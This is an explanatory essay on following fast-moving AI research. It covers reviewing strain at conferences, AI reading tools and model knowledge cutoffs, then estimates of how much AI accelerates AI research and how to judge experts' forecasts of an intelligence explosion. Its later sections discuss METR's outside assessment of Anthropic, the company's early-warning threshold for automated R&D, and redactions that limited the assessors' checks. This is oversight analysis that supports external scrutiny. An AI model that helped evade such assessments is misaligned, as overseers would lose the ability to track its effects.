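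ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, or about 4.2 each. If the same authors wrote 36% more papers, each reviewer would have to write about 5.7 reviews. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su describe the same imbalance at ICML, where the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions.

Some reviewers have AI write their reviews. ICLR ran two detectors on all its reviews and told the organisers in charge of each paper when both classified a review as entirely machine-written. It did not discard those reviews automatically, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may use AI to word a sound judgment. Conferences differ on how much AI help to allow. ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it, ICML assigned each reviewer to a strict or a permissive policy, and NeurIPS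 bans their use outside one voluntary experiment.

Even careful reviewing depends partly on chance. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS sent 10% of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and each accepted only about a quarter. In half the disagreements, the first committee accepted a paper that the second rejected, so the second committee rejected roughly half of the papers the first had accepted.

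Growth alone does not seem to have made the conference's decisions noticeably more random, at least until 2021. The conference had run a similar experiment in 2014, when it received less than a fifth as many submissions, and got about the same result. Nobody has published a comparable test for 2026, after the arrival of AI-written papers and reviews.

Acceptance at a major conference is decent evidence that several people found no obvious fault in a paper, but rejection is weak evidence against it.

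### Rationing submissions

Conference organisers have begun to limit submissions. ICLR now allows nobody to be an author on more than 20 submissions, a limit that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. A stricter rule for newcomers allows each author to submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. About 20% of submissions in 2026, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no qualified author, so they added to the reviewing load without contributing a reviewer. ICLR accepted these papers at about half the rate of the others but found many excellent ones among them, so a reader who ignores unknown names would miss good work. The organisers admit that newcomers may now offer a qualified researcher authorship solely to satisfy the rule.

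NeurIPS (2026) restricted AI use in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Authors had to write the papers substantially themselves and could use AI only for minor jobs such as copy-editing. After checking for AI text, the organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review. That is the number of papers that failed the check, which may differ from the number that broke the rule.

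The most unusual experiment is at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee (2026) argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee is trying to make authors show that they understand their results. Authors may submit at most five papers, which the conference publishes under their names straight away, and one author must explain each paper on video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

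Despite the rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about double the 800 or so that each of the two previous conferences received. There might have been even more without the rules. Even with a limit of five papers per person, 333 people working alone could submit 1,665 papers.

Another proposal would reduce the incentive to write so many papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory professors has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth recent paper would then not help a job application. This could work better than a limit at one conference, which authors can avoid by submitting elsewhere. But it depends on most departments taking part, because a candidate who expects half of them to keep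 counting papers still has a reason to write more.

### Citations, lists and popular accounts

Many readers follow other people's selections instead of sifting through every new paper. Citations are the traditional guide, but they take months or years to build up, by which time the models in a study may be obsolete. Billard and colleagues also found that the papers they judged notable did not necessarily have more citations or downloads.

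Curated lists are much faster. A good example is Sokolov and Kogan's, which has short, specific summaries of 20 of the 7,896 papers in the main track at NeurIPS 2026. Experts at Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, chose papers on problems that the company and its customers work on, which is sensible for those customers. Someone interested in AI and schools might find nothing on the list, but that wouldn't mean the conference had no papers on the subject.

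Social media is faster still, but what is already popular there gets more attention. Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, compared papers shared by two popular accounts with similar papers that the accounts hadn't shared. The median citation count was two to three times as high for the shared papers. The people running the accounts may be good at picking papers, or their posts may have made those papers well known. Either way, a reader who follows the accounts and then checks citation counts hasn't consulted two independent sources. To reduce the influence of famous names, Billard and colleagues suggest posting new papers by topic and making the authors' names less prominent.

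Newsletters add explanation and often catch exaggeration, but they also copy from one another. Three newsletters that repeat one company's announcement are one source.

### AI as a reading aid

A language model can read 300 papers in an afternoon, so using one is an obvious way to sift them. The robotics study is a useful test of this because five senior researchers had read the papers themselves and could compare their judgments with a model's.

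The models were fairly reliable at summarising single papers and collecting figures, but they failed at judging importance. They didn't notice when a paper tackled a problem that others had already solved, or when an abstract overstated what the paper delivered. It is easy to understand why they missed earlier solutions, which may appear nowhere in the text the model is reading.

This may not be a permanent limit. The standard was the experts' own view of what is notable, and other experts might have chosen differently. Findings that AI can't do something also go out of date quickly, as the previous section explained. Billard and colleagues also worry that if AI does learn to judge novelty, researchers who rely on it may lose the ability to judge it themselves.

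*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing "the treatment helped these patients" to "the treatment helps". The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones, and asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem. This error is especially serious for someone trying to keep up with AI, because it removes the details that show whether a result is current.

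How well an AI tool searches the literature depends heavily on its design. Asai and colleagues (2024) built *OpenScholar*, which searches passages from 45 million papers, ranks the results, writes an answer with citations, and then checks and revises its draft. When GPT-4o answered from memory, 78% to 90% of its citations were made up, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. In a blind comparison, experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to ones written by other experts 51% of the time, and 70% when it used GPT-4o to write them.

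GPT-4o is now an old model, and current chatbots usually search the web, so 78% to 90% isn't a reliable estimate of today's error rate. The comparison is still a good reason to use a tool that looks things up. A chatbot can also cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, and the only way to find out is to open the paper.

### What a model doesn't know about the present

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. Without a search tool, it may answer questions about later developments with information that was once correct but is now out of date. If a model's cutoff was nine months before its release and people have used it for three months, it lacks a year of developments. The ECI has a new leader about every seven weeks, so the model has missed around seven new leaders and cannot detect these changes without outside information.

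A model's official cutoff date can also be misleading. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training data contains much less text about the last months before the cutoff than about earlier ones. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that recent collections of web pages also contain many old copies of the same documents, so a model trained on them may reflect last year's version of a page more closely than this year's.

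*LLMLagBench*, by Pęzik and colleagues (2025), estimates a model's cutoff by testing it on a long series of dated news events and looking for the point where the quality of its answers drops. This works even if the company has never disclosed a date. Anyone can do a rough version by turning off web search and asking about one well-known event from each of the past 18 months.

Turning search on helps, but errors remain. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes a test in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics in October 2026, before the US elections. The chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers 14% of the time. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer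 interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

The 14% applies to one set of questions and can't be assumed to hold for research papers. It is still worrying, because voting rules have official, published answers. A question such as "What is the best evidence that chatbots help pupils learn?" has no official answer, and a wrong one is much harder to catch.

### A weekly routine

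About three hours a week is enough to follow a narrow subject reasonably well. The times below are a starting point.

1. Keep a written list of three to five questions, such as "Do chatbots improve patients' decisions?" A question makes it possible to reject a paper quickly, which a topic like "medical AI" doesn't.
2. Spend 20 minutes on first-hand news: the release notes of two or three companies and the current ECI ranking.
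3. Spend 30 minutes on new titles from one narrow search. Let an AI tool sort them by relevance to the questions, but not by importance. Read about ten abstracts and choose one paper.
4. Spend 90 minutes reading that paper, starting with the methods and the results. Read the abstract again at the end and see whether it claims too much.
5. Spend 25 minutes on two or three others with AI help. Ask for the models tested, the test dates, the number of participants and the exact passage that supports each answer, then find those passages in the paper. Look up a couple of the references too.
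6. Spend 15 minutes updating notes. For each claim, record the date, the model, and what new result would overturn it.

One way to check the search or AI tool is to look through 20 randomly chosen papers each month from those it rejected. If none was worth reading, that is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if 14% of the rejected papers were worthwhile, a random 20 would contain none of them about one time in twenty, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. After three months with the same result, or 60 papers, the highest plausible share falls to about 5%.

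### When the routine stops working

The clearest sign that a reader's regular sources are inadequate is that they miss an important result, which the reader then hears about weeks later from a colleague or a newspaper. One such miss is normal, but two or three in a quarter mean that the sources need changing.

Search terms also become outdated. Sokolov and Kogan compared the topics mentioned in abstracts at ICLR in April and at NeurIPS in December 2026. The share of papers on coding agents and on agents' memory more than doubled, while the share on "chain of thought", a term for a model's written reasoning, fell by about 40%. An alert for that phrase would have caught a smaller share of papers by December, even if researchers were still studying the same thing under a newer name. It helps to take new search terms from each good paper.

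If the folder of unread papers grows every week, the first filter is too loose. Deleting everything older than two months is usually better than trying to catch up. It's also a bad sign if the notes say things like "AI is poor at legal research" with no model or date, or if no entry has changed for several months in a fast-moving subject. A reader who has never found a mistake in the AI tool's output has probably stopped opening the papers.

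## Estimating how much AI is speeding up AI research

Three hours a week may be enough to follow a subject now, but results could arrive faster if AI does a growing share of AI research. The number of people who can check and explain those results could stay about the same. Outsiders could also fall further behind AI companies. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a new model can already be helping a company build its successor while the public still has only the previous generation.

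### What counts as a speed-up

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research advances with AI tools than it would without them. A speed-up of 2 means researchers make in one year the progress that would otherwise have taken two. Nobody can observe the same year without AI, so every estimate has to compare against a substitute, such as an earlier year, a group working without the tools, or people's own guesses.

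Figures about code are easier to collect. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since the figure measures the number of lines, not their quality.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to the speed-up. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's week, and AI now writes all the code, but instructing it and checking the result take 60% as long as writing the code did. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of a week, a speed-up of only 1.25 times.

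Speed on a single task can mislead too, because the other tasks hold up the whole. If coding takes a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if coding were instant, the factor would be only 2 unless the other half of the work also sped up.

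### When people change what they do

The main objection to this formula is that it assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice, they do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that coding one idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI, staff now try far more ideas, and to some extent they write the code instead of deciding in advance which ideas to test.

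Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimated how much difference this could make with a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function:

R = C^0.5 × W^0.5

R is the amount of research, C the amount of code and W the amount of other work. The exponents are 0.5 because Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

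| How much faster coding becomes | Speed-up with a fixed mix of tasks | Speed-up if people shift towards code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 times | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 |

If the mix of work stayed fixed, the amount of code could at most double, because it would grow only in step with everything else. Anthropic's eightfold increase therefore can't have come from people doing the same mix of work faster. Either they have moved towards work that needs more code, or AI uses more lines to do the same job. Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If it is worth half as much, code output has effectively risen fourfold and the speed-up is 2. Including any help that AI gives with other work would raise the estimate.

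### Trials that people no longer want to join

A randomised trial avoids much of this guesswork because it assigns AI use at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) describes the best-known one, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

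The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, though people still cite it. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the programmers' own estimates of how AI changed their speed and the measured effect remains more relevant, because it affects how to interpret every survey since.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably tell how long each task took.

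Refusals can make a trial underestimate the speedup, because the developers who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse to work without it. Suppose half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and refuse to join, and the rest work 1.1 times as fast. The trial's estimate will then be 1.1, however many tasks it includes. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants told its staff, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

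So the most reliable method works less well as the tools get better. It also becomes more expensive, because the tasks take longer and longer to do without AI than with it. A trial with programmers also measures only programming, while AI researchers have to choose experiments and wait for the results as well.

### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are cheap to run and can cover any kind of work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, researchers and founders. It asked them how long the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more useful their work had become (value).

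The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. But without AI the researcher might never have built one, and it hardly improves the project. Value is therefore closer than speed to a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

People may overestimate value too. METR examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 40-point gap, though they may also have overcorrected for it or do work where AI helps less. Answers to two of the value questions should also have roughly matched, but didn't.

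The respondents also don't represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the sample regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The survey is decent evidence that keen users believe AI has made their work somewhat more valuable, but we can't tell from it whether the true figure for them is 1.2 or 2.

Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions and partly relied on their answers to argue that its models were safe. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users among its staff reported a median speed-up of 2x and an average above 3x. In a comment shared on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated but thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. The surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 participants.

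In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

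Outside estimates from the same months were lower than most of these self-reports. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by the time Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on research as a whole would have been smaller.

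### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. METR asked whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and then how much of any change was due to AI. This method starts from research results, so people don't have to imagine their work without AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. It did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without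 that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Most of the team agreed that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The public part of the evidence is the 1.9-fold rise in the growth of Anthropic's capability index, mentioned earlier. METR's 95% confidence interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

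When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was lower, at a factor of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. OpenAI's models had sped up first, so part of Anthropic's later acceleration may have been catching up.

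METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other factors may have contributed, especially in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, though, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its estimate.

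Combining the two estimates gives a rough figure for how much AI speeds up research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the old pace by 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same formula gives about 1.2 and 2.6. These figures assume that Anthropic would have kept its old pace without AI. If good ideas are getting harder to find, its progress would have slowed, and the true speed-up from AI is larger.

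The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had already given a figure of at least 1.5.

Small differences around 2 matter because a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its public risk report in August, the company described a significant speed-up that had not reached 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed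 the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public document understated the acceleration overall, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

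### How fast would the researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for progress to double, researchers must work far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. If better methods used to supply half of all progress and compute is still growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's share and uses a range of 2 to 3.

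Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a formula like Kwa's, researchers have to get 4 to 9 times as much work done (the square of 2 to 3). The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is around 10. That would mean a researcher doing everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. Adding nine colleagues would help less, because they would get in one another's way.

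In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the polls are weak confirmation, because people tend to overestimate their own speed, and METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the bottleneck formula. If at least a tenth of a researcher's work had not become faster, and the mix of tasks stayed the same, the speed-up would be below 10. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

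The answer depends heavily on how much researchers matter compared with compute. If the exponent on researchers is 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving methods by 2 to 3 times requires a speed-up of only about 2.7 to 4.8 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder. The true speed-up for researchers may well be in that range, or AI may be causing less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Cotra accepts that the estimate of 10 is very uncertain, so forecasts that compound from it are uncertain too.

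### Google's two answers

At first sight, Google DeepMind's evidence points the other way. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the lab's AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

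By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in late November that recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work behind each gain while overall progress continues at the old rate, because progress would have slowed without AI. The lab may also have changed between the two statements, although two months is a short time for that. Or AI may let the lab release models more often without increasing how much progress it makes each year.

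The October finding is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark of how fast DeepMind's models are improving, because it relies on a measured index. Kavukcuoglu was talking about the cause and gave no number. The index doesn't establish the cause either, because it compares DeepMind with its own past, not with how it would be doing without AI tools.

The difference between DeepMind and Anthropic may be real, since one company could have better internal models or use them more. But each used its own index and baseline, and a company can double a slow pace of improvement more easily than a fast one. METR's result of 1.4 for all developers together falls between the two accounts, but it measures faster progress from any cause, so AI's part in it may be smaller.

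### A measurement that could settle it

The missing evidence is a comparison of research teams with and without the newest AI, over several months and with equal compute. It should measure the teams' results, such as how much they reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Counting experiments or lines of code would only measure activity.

A company could run a randomized experiment without taking AI away from anyone for long. Each time it has a new internal model, it could give it to a randomly chosen half of its teams and to the rest two months later. That would measure how much more the new model speeds up research than the old one, and the results for successive models could be combined. It would not measure the speed-up over working with no AI. METR suggests supplementing its surveys with a harsher test, in which people state how much money they would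 accept to give up AI for a month and some of them then actually lose it.

Such an experiment would have problems. Teams in one company share their discoveries, so the teams without the model would still benefit from it, and the measured difference would be smaller than the model's real effect. Important advances are rare, and one lucky idea could outweigh everything else a team did that year, so a company would need many teams or several rounds to get a clear result. A company racing competitors may not want to hold back half its researchers, even for two months.

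Only the AI companies can run this experiment, but outsiders should check it too. METR's time at Anthropic shows that outsiders can get close to the necessary data. However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. A regulator with legal powers could see the redacted material without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the material.

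Companies could start with better surveys, which cost little. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of each worker. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all asked the same questions every few months, changes in the answers would be more informative than any single figure, because a trend can still be visible when people always overestimate by a similar amount.

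Outsiders can follow public contests in the meantime. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to sort the improvements into human and AI contributions. Other METR researchers have looked at whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms are arriving faster. Anyone can check these records, but training a small model quickly is very different from building the next frontier system, where a single experiment can use thousands of chips.

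## Weighing what experts say

Outsiders can check very little of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, so most people have to rely on experts. The experts disagree widely, and several well-known ones changed their forecasts in November 2026. Some of what they know goes out of date about as fast as the models do, but some of it stays useful for years. An easy first step in judging experts is to compare their old forecasts with what happened.

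### Forecasts that now have answers

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict. From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to the institute's posts, the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting events. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

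By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
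| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the experts by less. But the same improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

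People have overestimated AI too, especially when they assumed that a system that could do one task would soon do the whole job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading images.

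Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. A single expert who departs from the trend therefore needs a specific reason.

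A good short-term record is weak evidence about someone's long-term views. Participants who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than those who did badly. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

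Few forecasts about AI can yet be scored against outcomes. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this shortage a major weakness of the field. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose 339 experts answer new questions roughly every month. Their monthly answers can at least show when opinion changed, and researchers will be able to score the short-term forecasts well before 2030.

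### Surveys of opinions from 2023

Surveys reach many more experts, but their results can be old. In early 2026, the most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite was published in a journal in October 2025, but it had questioned thousands of AI researchers in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. The median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The 2047 estimate is therefore evidence of what researchers thought in 2023, and their views may have changed since.

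The same researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years after their median forecast for machines that can do everything. The later date also depends on businesses adopting the technology, but the gap is still surprisingly long. Wording alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, so a survey date is hard to interpret without the exact question.

### Three forecasts from November

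The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in that year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published it and that their median dates were later. (If a forecaster thinks an event might take decades, the most likely year can come well before the date by which it has a 50% chance.)

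The group has since revised its forecasts several times. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said that better evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

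Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier after less than three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. In the previous forecasts, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

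METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to the 1.8 from the previous section. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. These estimates support each other less than they seem to, because several depend on METR's report or on other data about Anthropic. If METR's figure is too high, several of them will be too early.

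The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change three days later. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel instead predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

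Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's two figures are consistent, because someone can think an early explosion is possible but expect it to take much longer.

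### Where the disagreement lies

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. Better AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably continue long enough to fit many years of progress into one. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it will.

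Patel's argument from mathematics concerns an earlier step, whether AI can do the research at all. Mathematicians value new concepts as well as proofs, and Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI generating profound new questions. But AI companies mostly want methods that work, and a system that combines known ideas nonstop could find many of them. The argument is reasonable, but checking results takes far fewer resources in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without testing anything in the world, whereas researchers may need thousands of chips to find out whether a new training method works in a large model.

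The successes in mathematics were also a selected group. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. A company can choose to publish only its successes. A high failure rate may not matter much in AI research, since one good method out of ten could still justify the nine failures if each attempt took few resources.

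Some people object based on their own experience. One reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that they saw nothing like the change Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that people underestimate how hard it is to automate a whole job, partly because models still learn poorly from experience. Others accept that AI's abilities are improving rapidly but expect institutions to determine how quickly it has effects. An office worker, an AI researcher and an economist can therefore give very different answers to "How soon will AI change everything?" even if they agree about what each model can do.

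The outcome won't do much to settle whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better forecaster in general. Suppose Kokotajlo gives an explosion before 2029 a 50% chance and Erdil gives it 20%. If it doesn't happen, Erdil will have given the actual outcome 80% and Kokotajlo 50%, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. If it does happen, the ratio will be only 2.5 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favor. Erdil also made some forecasts for 2027 that are easier to check, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

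### Is it a bad sign when experts keep changing their minds?

Forecasters should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, so revising often isn't a fault in itself. But a good forecaster can't predict which way the next revision will go. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance today and expects to give it 50% next month should give it something closer to 50% now.

Probability theory also gives a rough limit on how much a forecast should move. If p is the first probability, the squared changes between then and the final outcome should add up, on average over many questions, to

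p × (1 − p)

If a forecast starts at 50%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question is resolved. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20%, then to 80% and back to 20%, already has a total of 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.81. One such case could be bad luck, but someone who does this on question after question is overreacting to news. Totals that are consistently too small are a sign of reacting too slowly.

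Too few of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have resolved to apply this test. Its revisions in April, August and November 2026 all moved towards earlier dates. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the project updates too slowly. The wider pattern is more suspicious. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They consider the agreement a stronger signal because the methods differ. But forecasters also read the same news and each other's work, and a long run of changes in one direction suggests that many of them adjusted too little each time.

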